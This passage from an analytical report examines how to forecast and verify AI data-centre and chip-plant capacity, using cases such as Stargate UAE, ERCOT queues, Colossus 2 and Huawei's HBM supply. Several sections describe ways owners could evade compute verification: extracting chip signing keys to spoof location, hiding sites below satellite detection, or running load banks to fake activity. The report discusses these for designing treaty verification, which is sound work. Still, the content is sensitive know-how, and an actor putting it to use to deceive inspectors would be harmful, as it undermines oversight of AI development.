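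If 200 MW opens by the end of December, Khazna will have met its target, but the first phase will be 300 MW smaller than officials promised in June. Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028. Its optimistic date is the third quarter of 2027, assuming that work on eight more buildings started in parallel in December 2025.

The remaining 4 gigawatts may be built elsewhere. Four of Reuters' sources said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE, although the first gigawatt would stay where it was. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a new masterplan. In late November, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (The National, 2026) still described a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Splitting up the campus would lower the count for the largest site but not for the UAE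 as a whole. It could also make the chips less useful for large training runs, which The National notes work best when chips sit close together.

### Why grid queues overstate demand

Data-centre developers request more grid power than they will use because requests are cheap to file and a late one can delay a project by years. A developer that needs one 500 MW site might apply to utilities in three places and build wherever it can get power first. If all three utilities report the request to the regional grid operator, 500 MW of demand appears as 1,500 MW in the forecast. Other applicants have no tenant or financing yet but apply because land with a place in the queue is easier to sell.

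Texas tried to discourage duplicate and speculative electricity requests with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6. Large new users have to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. The disclosure should help with duplicates. The fee probably won't deter a speculator who hopes to sell a large site, because it is tiny compared with the cost of building one, which Epoch AI estimates at $37.9 billion for Stargate UAE's gigawatt.

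A forecast from the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), shows how large the overstatement could be. In April 2026, ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast of 367,790 MW of demand in 2032 (ERCOT, 2026). Its record peak, set in August 2023, is 85,508 MW, so demand would have to more than quadruple in nine years. ERCOT told the state's utility commission that it had concerns about using these figures for planning because, in Texas Scorecard's paraphrase, many of the projects may be delayed, scaled down or never built.

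ERCOT had already developed a way to discount requests. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) divides large requests into two groups. "Contracts" have a signed agreement from all parties and a financial commitment. "Officer letters" have no signed agreement, but an executive at the local transmission company vouches for the project in writing. For its adjusted forecast in 2025, ERCOT made three changes, which roughly match the three ways a plan can fall short:

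- It counted projects supported only by an officer letter at 55.4 percent of the requested power, because many such projects had not materialised.
- It counted data centres at 49.8 percent, because they had drawn much less power than they requested.
- It moved starting dates back by 180 days.

Under ERCOT's adjustments, a 1,000 MW data centre with only an officer letter would count as about 276 MW (1,000 × 0.554 × 0.498), half a year after its requested date. With a signed contract, it would count as 498 MW. S&P Global reported in June 2025 that ERCOT was using these adjustments to argue that it should not have to plan for the higher forecast, which resulted from a 2023 state law that gave weight to officer letters.

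These percentages can't be applied directly to a compute threshold. A data centre that draws half the power it requested may have installed fewer chips than planned, or it may have installed all of them and requested more power than they needed. The 49.8 percent figure is useful for planning power lines, but it could understate the computing power on the site.

In 2026 ERCOT again asked to adjust its forecast. In May it proposed two alternative methods, one of which used a historical realisation rate, meaning how often earlier computing projects had received power (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT also planned to start studying requests in groups, under a plan called Batch Zero (ERCOT, 2026). It had studied them one at a time, so each study could depend on earlier projects that might later withdraw. Because it was unclear which projects were real, the adjusted forecast had to wait until ERCOT classified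 the first group in mid-August, and the commission let it skip two planning reports in the meantime (ERCOT, 2026).

Texas also ordered an audit in August 2026, which could replace a general discount with facts about each project if it checks whether the applicant controls the land, has a customer and has filed the same project elsewhere. That month, Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* reported nearly $90 billion of data-centre construction under way in the state, where officials had just imposed a moratorium on new approvals. Construction spending is a better guide than the queue to what will open in the next year or two, but it omits projects that could start later.

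Ohio offers the clearest evidence of how requests for power change when data centres must commit to paying for it. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data-centre agreements in central Ohio in March 2023 and accumulated about 30 gigawatts of requests. In July 2025 the state's regulator approved new terms that require large data centres to show that they can pay, and to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell to about 13 gigawatts.

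The 57 percent of requests that disappeared from the queue were not necessarily fake, since some developers may have taken real projects to a state with easier terms. Some of the remaining 13 gigawatts may also never be built. But if a threshold had counted grid requests in early 2025, measured capacity would have fallen sharply later that year even though no one had cancelled a building under construction.

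Projects to supply power to the grid have a longer record. They make up most of the 2,300 gigawatts waiting for connection in the United States, so that total is a poor measure of data-centre demand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 14 percent of the capacity in connection requests made between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. Solar farms and gas plants face different costs from data centres, so 14 percent is not a sound forecast for AI.

 

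### Chip plants

Chip plants take longer than data centres, and their promised dates are correspondingly less certain. These five had very different outcomes:

| Plant | First announced | Promised start | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Nanjing, China | December 2015 | Second half of 2018 | Around May 2018 |
| TSMC Arizona, first plant | May 2020 | 2024 | Last quarter of 2024 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first plant | November 2021 | End of 2024 | December 2024 |
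| Intel Ohio, first plant | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031, on Intel's schedule of February 2025 |
| Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC), China | November 2017 | End of 2019 | Never |

TSMC Arizona began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, the year the company had originally targeted, despite the plant's reputation for delay. In July 2023, TSMC had pushed the start of production back to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers. The plant still took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, compared with about three at Kumamoto, which makes less advanced chips.

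Intel's Ohio plant is at least five years behind its original schedule. Intel broke ground in September 2022 and has spent heavily on the site, so the plant counts as capacity under construction. A forecaster would have been wrong to give it a high weight for 2026 on that basis, but would also go too far by treating it as cancelled. Intel has tied the pace of work to customer demand, which satellite images of the site can't show.

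HSMC planned to spend about 128 billion yuan, hired a former TSMC executive to run the company and put up buildings in Wuhan, but it never made a chip. In December 2019 it celebrated the arrival of an advanced lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on wafers, and within weeks it had pledged the machine as security for a bank loan. The district government warned of a funding gap in July 2020 and later took the company over. HSMC told its remaining staff to leave in early 2021. The construction and the delivery of an expensive machine were evidence that HSMC was spending money, but not that it had enough to finish.

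The broadest study of construction times is John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020 and finds an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. The US average was 736 days, rising to 918 for plants built in the 2010s. TSMC Arizona took roughly 1,300 days. The study covers plants that reached production, so it would exclude HSMC. It can help estimate how late a plant will be if it opens, but not how many plants will never open.

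Research on data centres has similar gaps. Epoch AI tracks how long major US campuses take to reach gigawatt scale after construction starts, but it uses the earliest date it expects each site to have reached a milestone, so the times may be too short. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of US data centre projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Those totals separate cancellation from delay, but they cover only projects affected by local opposition and don't include the value of all the projects that could have been blocked. There is therefore no dependable cancellation rate for AI data centres, only individual cases and partial counts.

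Some data centres are built unusually fast. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, says it built its first Memphis cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days in 2024. It used an existing factory building, which removed one of the slowest steps. A rule that assumed every large site takes two years to build would have missed this cluster.

### Turning a record into weights

A forecaster can estimate a weight by listing every project that was at the same stage on some past date and checking how much of the planned capacity was working a fixed time later. In an invented example, ten data centres, each planned at 500 MW, are under construction on the same day. Two years later, four run at full capacity, one runs at 300 MW, three are unfinished and two are abandoned. The working capacity is 2,300 MW out of a planned 5,000 MW, so the two-year weight is 0.46.

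If two of the unfinished sites open at full size in the following year, the three-year weight is 0.66. The abandoned sites have to stay in the calculation, because a forecaster who counted only the five sites open after two years would find 2,300 MW out of a planned 2,500 and conclude that 92 percent of planned capacity gets built.

The same method can separate the three kinds of shortfall:

weight = chance of being built at all × chance of being ready by the date, if built × share of planned size

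A project with a 50 percent chance of being built, a 50 percent chance of being ready in time if it is built, and an expected 80 percent of its planned size has a weight of 0.2. A project that is almost certain to be built but likely to be late could have the same weight for the chosen date, but a very different weight for a date five years later.

The expected capacity is then the sum of each project's planned size times its weight. Take an invented programme the size of the Abu Dhabi campus, with 200 MW running, 800 MW under construction and 4,000 MW announced. With weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.2:

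(200 × 1) + (800 × 0.7) + (4,000 × 0.2) = 1,560 MW

The weights below are also invented, to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Case | Running | Under construction | Announced | Expected MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original date | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1,560 |
| Earlier date | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 440 |
| Later date | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2,520 |
| Original date, less faith in announcements | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1,160 |

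Changing the weight on announced capacity by 0.1 moves the total by 400 MW, while the same change for capacity under construction moves it by 80 MW. The weight on announced capacity also has the least evidence behind it. More than half of the 1,560 MW estimate comes from a guess about 4,000 MW that nobody has started to build, so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

The correct weight depends on the date at real sites too. For the six Abilene buildings due by mid-2026, it was about 0.33 at the end of June and 0.67 on 10 September. A threshold set for "2026" without a specific day would have allowed either weight.

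The expected total can also mislead when a few large projects dominate it. Suppose the 800 MW and the 4,000 MW will each be either complete or absent on the chosen date, and that the two outcomes are independent. There are four possible totals:

- 200 MW, with a probability of 24 percent
- 1,000 MW, with a probability of 56 percent
- 4,200 MW, with a probability of 6 percent
- 5,000 MW, with a probability of 14 percent

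The possible outcomes average 1,560 MW, but none is close to that figure. With a 1,500 MW threshold, the expected capacity would be above the threshold even though the chance of crossing it was only 20 percent. The probability of crossing is more useful than the expected capacity for a rule of this kind.

Averages work better for large groups of unrelated projects. If the 4,000 MW consisted of twenty independent 200 MW projects, each with a 20 percent chance of being built, an average of four would be built, and there would be about a 1 percent chance that none would. ERCOT's position is closer to this because it plans for many customers at once. But AI projects often depend on the same things. The UAE's sites all need US chip licences and new power plants, and they all face the risk of another Iranian attack. The National reported that in November 2026 President Trump also threatened to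 tax American companies that build data centres overseas. Any of these could delay the whole programme, so adding more sites would not make the forecast much more reliable.

For a single project, the average is a starting point that specific evidence should soon replace. A weight based only on whether construction had begun would have been the same for HSMC and TSMC Arizona, though TSMC had run chip plants for decades and HSMC had never run one. By late July 2026, Abilene's last four buildings had roofs and a substation that looked complete, and the same developer had already finished four others beside them. That evidence justified a much higher weight than 0.7 for the following year, but it didn't show which month the chips would start running.

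## How can outsiders tell how much of a data centre is running?

Satellite images showed analysts roofs and a substation that looked finished at Abilene, but not whether the buildings held chips or whether the chips were on. Other methods provide some of this information, but the most informative ones require the owner's cooperation.

### What satellites show

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

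Satellite images are good at exposing false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared Khazna's statements about its Ajman data centre with dated images. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

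Once a building is finished, its exterior changes little. Cars outside suggest that staff are present, but they are poor evidence that chips are running.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power they can draw for long. Epoch AI uses this to estimate a site's power:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, such as air-cooled chillers or evaporative cooling towers.
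2. Count the units and their fans, and measure the fans or the floor area of each unit.
3. Estimate the capacity of one unit from a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Convert the total into IT power, meaning power for computing equipment, and then into power for the whole site.

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

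The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and its model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW. Few estimates are that close, and product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be double or half the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's figure was 77 to 118 percent of it, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data. More broadly, Epoch AI found that 80 percent of its IT power estimates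 fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 500 MW, there is about a four in five chance that the true value is between 360 and 700 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet such a building can house tens of thousands of chips.

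Even a perfect count of the cooling equipment shows only the load it could support. Converting that load into compute also requires an assumption about the type of chip, which Epoch AI often has to infer from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

### Heat, permits and power supply

Thermal images are better evidence of operation because they record the heat that equipment gives off. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images, released one of a large bitcoin mine in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres. It claimed that the image distinguished active parts of the site from dormant ones in near real time. However, the satellite most likely took the picture in 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com. SatVu did not publish a comparison with metered power, so the accuracy of the method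 is unknown. The company's replacement satellite, HotSat-2, was launched in March 2026.

An image also records only one moment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for sites whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day because their chips run constantly. This method would not distinguish AI from other steady computing, such as bitcoin mining.

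Permits describe what an owner plans or may legally install. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they list backup generators and gas turbines, whose capacity often matches the site's peak load. Some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup, so estimates based on their generators would be too low. Permits can also lag behind what is installed. xAI had sought permits for 15 gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data centre, but a photographer flying over the site found 35 in spring 2025.

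Utility records show how much power a site can receive. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said Colossus 1 had 150 MW of grid supply and had requested another 150 MW. Cleanview concluded from satellite images that the second substation was finished. It added the 12 remaining turbines and estimated total supply at about 500 MW, although the site's published capacity was 300 MW. Owners build in spare supply, so this figure is also an upper limit on the power the site uses.

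### Colossus 2 and the gigawatt

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, which he called the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", was operational and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, and probably would not reach a gigawatt until May. ITC.ua reproduced both posts in *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) and gave the site's cooling capacity as 350 megawatts.

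Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now gives this history:

| Date | Evidence | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | None listed |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines and batteries look connected | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | More chillers and turbines installed; a large condenser array almost complete | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First condenser array working, second about half built | 490 MW |
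| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW and power for about 900 MW | 946 MW |
| 25 February 2027 | Projection: third building complete | 1,531 MW |

The early estimates are well supported. SemiAnalysis, in *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, separately counted 119 chillers in August 2025 and also estimated about 200 MW. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". That figure comes from its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. False statements in an S-1 can bring legal liability.

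The 946 MW estimate is less independent than it looks. Epoch AI reads "compute power" as power for the chip servers and multiplies server power by 1.14 to include other computing equipment. The S-1 gave 210 MW for the first cluster, 220 MW for the second and more than 400 MW for the next expansion:

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 MW

The last 400 MW was only planned when SpaceX filed. By June, the site had nearly enough cooling and power, so Epoch AI concluded that the company had carried out the plan. The estimate therefore relies partly on the company's plan, because the outside evidence supports slightly less than the planned amount.

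Epoch AI kept the 946 MW estimate for Colossus 2 in its November update of *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which ranked it second to Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site (1,037 MW). The ranking is based on how much power sites can draw, which may be more than they use.

Whether Colossus 2 has reached a gigawatt depends on whether the definition uses total power or IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, its total power would have passed a gigawatt between April, when it was about 690 MW, and June, when it was about 1,320 MW. On Epoch AI's figures, its IT power had not passed a gigawatt by November, but an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW. The method was accurate enough to refute Musk's claim in January, when the estimate was a quarter of a gigawatt, but not to enforce a threshold of exactly 1,000 MW in November.

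Outsiders can also be too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of total power in February. Musk's figure of almost a gigawatt for the site's new grid connection is hard to check, because the last utility approval that Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) could document was for just something above 100 MW.

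### What the owner can prove

A chip registry would give each chip's serial number, its buyer and where the buyer installed it. Sales records alone give much less information about location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner but had identified the data centres for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI's coverage has since grown to an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. A registry fails if an owner resells chips without reporting the sale or moves them after registration.

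Location software can show that a chip has power at a given moment and is within a certain distance of a server. The server, whose position is known, sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, is at most 400 kilometres away. A delay can make the chip seem farther away but not nearer. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret signing key can have another machine reply in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent tampering, and that methods based on GPS can be fooled with false signals. Even a genuine reply reveals little about the work the chip is doing.

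Power meters are accurate, but their readings are easy to misinterpret. A fully working site can draw much less than its capacity because its designers allowed for headroom. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites modelling in which applying the servers' utilisation to the whole site's capacity overstated the site's load by 9 to 18 percentage points. If servers averaged 70 percent of their rated power, the site might average only 52 to 61 percent of its capacity, so a reading of 55 percent would not show that half the chips were missing.

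An inspector can compare a random sample of chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. If an owner claims 100,000 chips and 10 percent are missing, checking 50 random positions gives a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 2 percent are missing, the chance falls to about 64 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors also compare the building with its design documents, as nuclear inspectors do, so that nobody can add a hidden room. It also proposes cameras, which would make it harder to move chips between visits.

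### From a powered building to a usable cluster

Colossus 2 had cooling for 200 MW in September 2025, before its turbines were fully connected. Between October and January it gained more cooling and turbines, but Epoch AI did not raise its estimate of the computing equipment in use. Owners install power and cooling first because chips are the most expensive part and lose value while idle. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs about $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities and $26 billion for servers and networking. An owner could therefore have a complete, powered building and still lack two thirds of the total money needed.

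Installed chips also need a fast network before they can train one large model together. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, describe a standard design for 8,192 chips that needs 292 network switches. They also cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 110,000 would have one about every 28 minutes. A company that cannot recover quickly from failures may be unable to use its chips for a large training run.

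The owner may also have divided the chips among customers. Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business all use Colossus 2, so none of them necessarily has access to all of its 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

A timed test would give better evidence. At 40 percent of peak performance, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.4 × 10^23 training operations in an hour. If only half of them could work together, the same job would take about two hours. An inspector would have to watch the site's outside connections, since the owner might otherwise send part of the work elsewhere.

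### Finding sites that nobody declared

All of this assumes that outsiders know where the data centre is. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites would miss a hidden site smaller than about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

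Koopmanschap and Barten's main test is Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence for a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If someone is, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

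The US threshold for remote access, at 758 H100s, is far below what satellites can reliably find. BIS therefore has to depend on sales records, customer checks and informants.

Electricity data could help with larger sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using unusually high consumption to choose which sites to inspect. But a steady 10 MW load could also be a bitcoin mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant, so there would be many false alarms.

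Teague and colleagues considered whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that power and cooling were manageable but that repairs would be a severe obstacle. Once the site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat unless the water was shallow and calm. Construction would be easier to notice, because few shipyards can make the pressure vessels and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Their desk study included no detection trials. They concluded that underground sites or disguised industrial buildings were more likely hiding places.

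### Making an idle site look active

An owner may want to exaggerate how much of a data centre is running, for instance to impress investors or to meet a threshold that would loosen a restriction. Heat and power use are easy to fake. Builders already test new data centres with load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for servers. A site full of load banks would draw real power, run its chillers and look active in a thermal image.

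A rule shouldn't rely on heat or power use alone to tell whether a data centre is running, because an owner without chips could imitate both with heaters. For a finished 200 MW building, the missing servers and networking would cost about $5.2 billion under Epoch AI's cost model. Running 200 MW of heaters for a month would cost about $7 million, assuming electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour. There don't seem to be public cases of an AI company doing this.

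Even when the chips are real, power draw can overstate how much they are being used. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026) assumes that idle general-purpose servers draw half their peak power, though AI chips may behave differently. If the assumption held and power rose in a straight line with use, a site drawing 60 percent of its peak would be doing only a fifth of the work it could. The owner could also run pointless calculations at full power, which would pass a meter test and a serial-number check. That hardly matters for a rule about what a site *could* do, because the chips evidently work, but to enforce a rule about actual use, an inspector would need job records or confirmation from paying customers.

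The evidence therefore has to match the stage that the owner claims to have reached:

| Stage claimed | Least evidence that would establish it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A dated statement that names the owner, place and size | Rumours may describe the same project twice |
| Land and permits secured | A title or lease, plus the permits on file | An application may fail |
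| Power contracted | A signed agreement that commits the owner to pay | A place in a grid queue costs little |
| Under construction | Two dated satellite images that show building work between them | Press releases can run ahead of the work |
| Power connected | The utility's confirmation, or meter readings from on-site generators | A finished substation may not be live |
| Chips installed | Serial numbers that match the maker's records, with a random check on site | Cooling, heat and power can all be present without chips |
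| One usable cluster | A timed job across all the claimed chips, with outside connections monitored | Working chips may lack a fast network or serve separate customers |
| Sustained use | Months of metered power, plus job records or customers' confirmation | Heaters and idle chips also draw power |

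## How can outsiders tell what a chip plant produces?

The closest equivalent to a power meter for a chip plant is a count of the wafers that enter production, but this count is even easier to misread. A full plant may be making phone processors, or AI dies that the company can't finish because it has no memory to package with them. To estimate AI chip output, an analyst has to follow the wafers through several more steps, and companies keep most of the numbers private.

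### From wafers to finished chips

The analyst starts with the wafers that the plant allocates to AI chips and works out how many working dies they give. A packaging line then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and some of the packages fail. The scarcest input sets the output, so the number of finished chips is the packaging yield times the smallest of these:

- working dies ÷ dies per chip
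- working HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- the number of packages the line can assemble

A hypothetical plant starts 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips. Each wafer has room for 60 dies and each finished chip uses two, so the plant could make 3.6 million chips a year if every die worked. If only 40 percent work, it can make 1.44 million. But each chip also needs eight HBM stacks, and the company can get only 4 million stacks a year, enough for 500,000 chips. If a fifth of the packages then fail, it has 400,000 chips to sell.

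The owner could truthfully announce a capacity of 3.6 million chips. Memory limits the plant's output, so doubling the plant's size or raising the die yield to 60 percent would add nothing. Another million memory stacks would be enough for 125,000 more chips before packaging losses. The plant makes enough spare dies each year for another 940,000 chips, so a new memory supplier, or a design that uses a different kind of memory, could raise output quickly without any change visible by satellite.

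HBM has its own yield, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer in an eight-layer stack has a 96 percent chance of working, about 72 percent of stacks work. At 84 percent per layer, only about 25 percent do.

### Why memory limits Huawei

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is Huawei's main supplier of dies in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors, the generation that Huawei's Ascend AI chips need. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. They forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative.

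Huawei needs only a small part of the 60,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. If all of them were Ascend 950s, they would need 3 million dies, or about 3,900 wafers a month at about 64 working dies per wafer. If only a fifth of the dies worked, they would need about 8,700 wafers a month. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reported in December 2026 that SMIC's capacity was limited and expanding slowly because it had trouble getting advanced tools. That is a reason to doubt the 60,000 figure, but the true figure would have to be far lower for the supply of dies to limit Ascend production, unless other customers took most of the wafers.

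The shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They thought Huawei could produce more than 5 million if it had enough HBM for all the dies SMIC could make.

Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese-made HBM supports the earlier forecast less than it appears to. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not independent. The chip counts also agree partly by luck, because the estimates differ in how much memory they cover. A 910C uses eight stacks and the newer 950DT uses four, so Epoch AI's 240,000 chips contain fewer than 1 million stacks, compared with 2 million in the earlier forecast. Some of that gap is memory that Epoch AI assigns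 to other Chinese chip designers.

Huawei's expected total is much higher than 300,000 because it found another type of memory it could use. Patel and colleagues had dismissed the slower type of memory used in phones as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI thinks Huawei put it in the Ascend 950PR, a chip for the stage of running a model that needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth. This matches the invented example, in which a company with spare dies changes its chip design and its output rises sharply.

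Sources even disagree about which type of memory the 950PR uses. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* describes a Huawei card built on the chip as having 112 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the chip doesn't use HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. If Tom's Hardware is right, either Huawei has a source of HBM missing from Epoch AI's model, or it has fewer of these chips than Epoch AI assumes.

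### CXMT's missing HBM

Reports during 2026 make even 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic. CXMT had aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of the year. South Korean companies began shipping that generation in 2022. In April, ZDNet Korea reported in *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* that CXMT's orders for materials and parts were still only large enough for samples. An industry source doubted that mass production would begin before 2027.

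By September, CXMT had started "risk production" of the next generation, HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Risk production is an early run before the maker has fully qualified the process. In October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that only 20 to 30 percent of the output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix. CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months. If it takes five months to get from wafer to finished chip, as Epoch AI assumes, a memory wafer started in October would not be in a working Ascend until March 2027.

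The December article in Hindustan Times said CXMT had begun producing HBM3 and that only a fifth of it was usable. Reuters' two unnamed sources gave a similar figure, but for HBM3E, so neither report confirms the other. Both suggest that yield is a serious problem. At a 25 percent yield, 30,000 wafers a month produce as many working stacks as about 10,700 would at SK Hynix's 70 percent, if the wafers hold the same number of dies. CXMT could nearly triple its output without buying more machines if it matched SK Hynix's yield.

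CXMT's total capacity says little about its HBM output. The company has three plants that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and Morgan Stanley thinks it could reach 500,000 a month in total by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Nearly all current output is ordinary memory for computers and phones. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that less than a tenth of CXMT's wafers will go to HBM in 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that the prospectus for CXMT's July share sale listed no HBM project.

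Epoch AI's estimate also includes HBM from XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan. It assumes XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, enough for about 28,000 of the 240,000 chips. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but in November 2026 Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line had produced anything.

### SMIC's million wafers

SMIC reported capacity of 1,116,000 wafers a month for the third quarter of 2026, with 97.3 percent in use, according to World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. The company counts in 8-inch wafers and treats each 12-inch wafer, the size that advanced plants use, as 2.25 of them, according to its *Interim Report* (2026). The total is therefore about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis's forecast of 60,000 for SMIC's advanced production would be 12 percent of it. Without the conversion, capacity appears to be almost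 19 times the forecast. The dies for 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take only 1 or 2 percent of the total.

A share that small can change a great deal without affecting the company-wide figure. If SMIC moved 5,000 wafers a month from phone processors to Ascend dies, its reported capacity and utilisation would stay the same, but at 64 working dies per wafer it would have enough dies for 1.9 million more chips a year. SMIC could also raise its total capacity by adding 5,000 wafers for car parts, without making any more AI chips.

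SMIC's revenue figures don't settle the question either, because they divide wafer sales into categories such as smartphones, consumer electronics, and industrial and automotive products, none of which isolates AI processors. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts in August that growth had come mostly from AI-related chips other than AI processors. In November he gave power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers as examples, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Such chips may end up in AI data centres, but they don't train or run models. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, argued in an analysis for United Daily News that most of SMIC's output is still at 28 nanometres or above, well behind what AI processors need.

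Even a complete breakdown of SMIC's wafers would miss some Chinese production. Huawei is building its own plants, and Patel and colleagues cite reporting that these could eventually produce more than SMIC.

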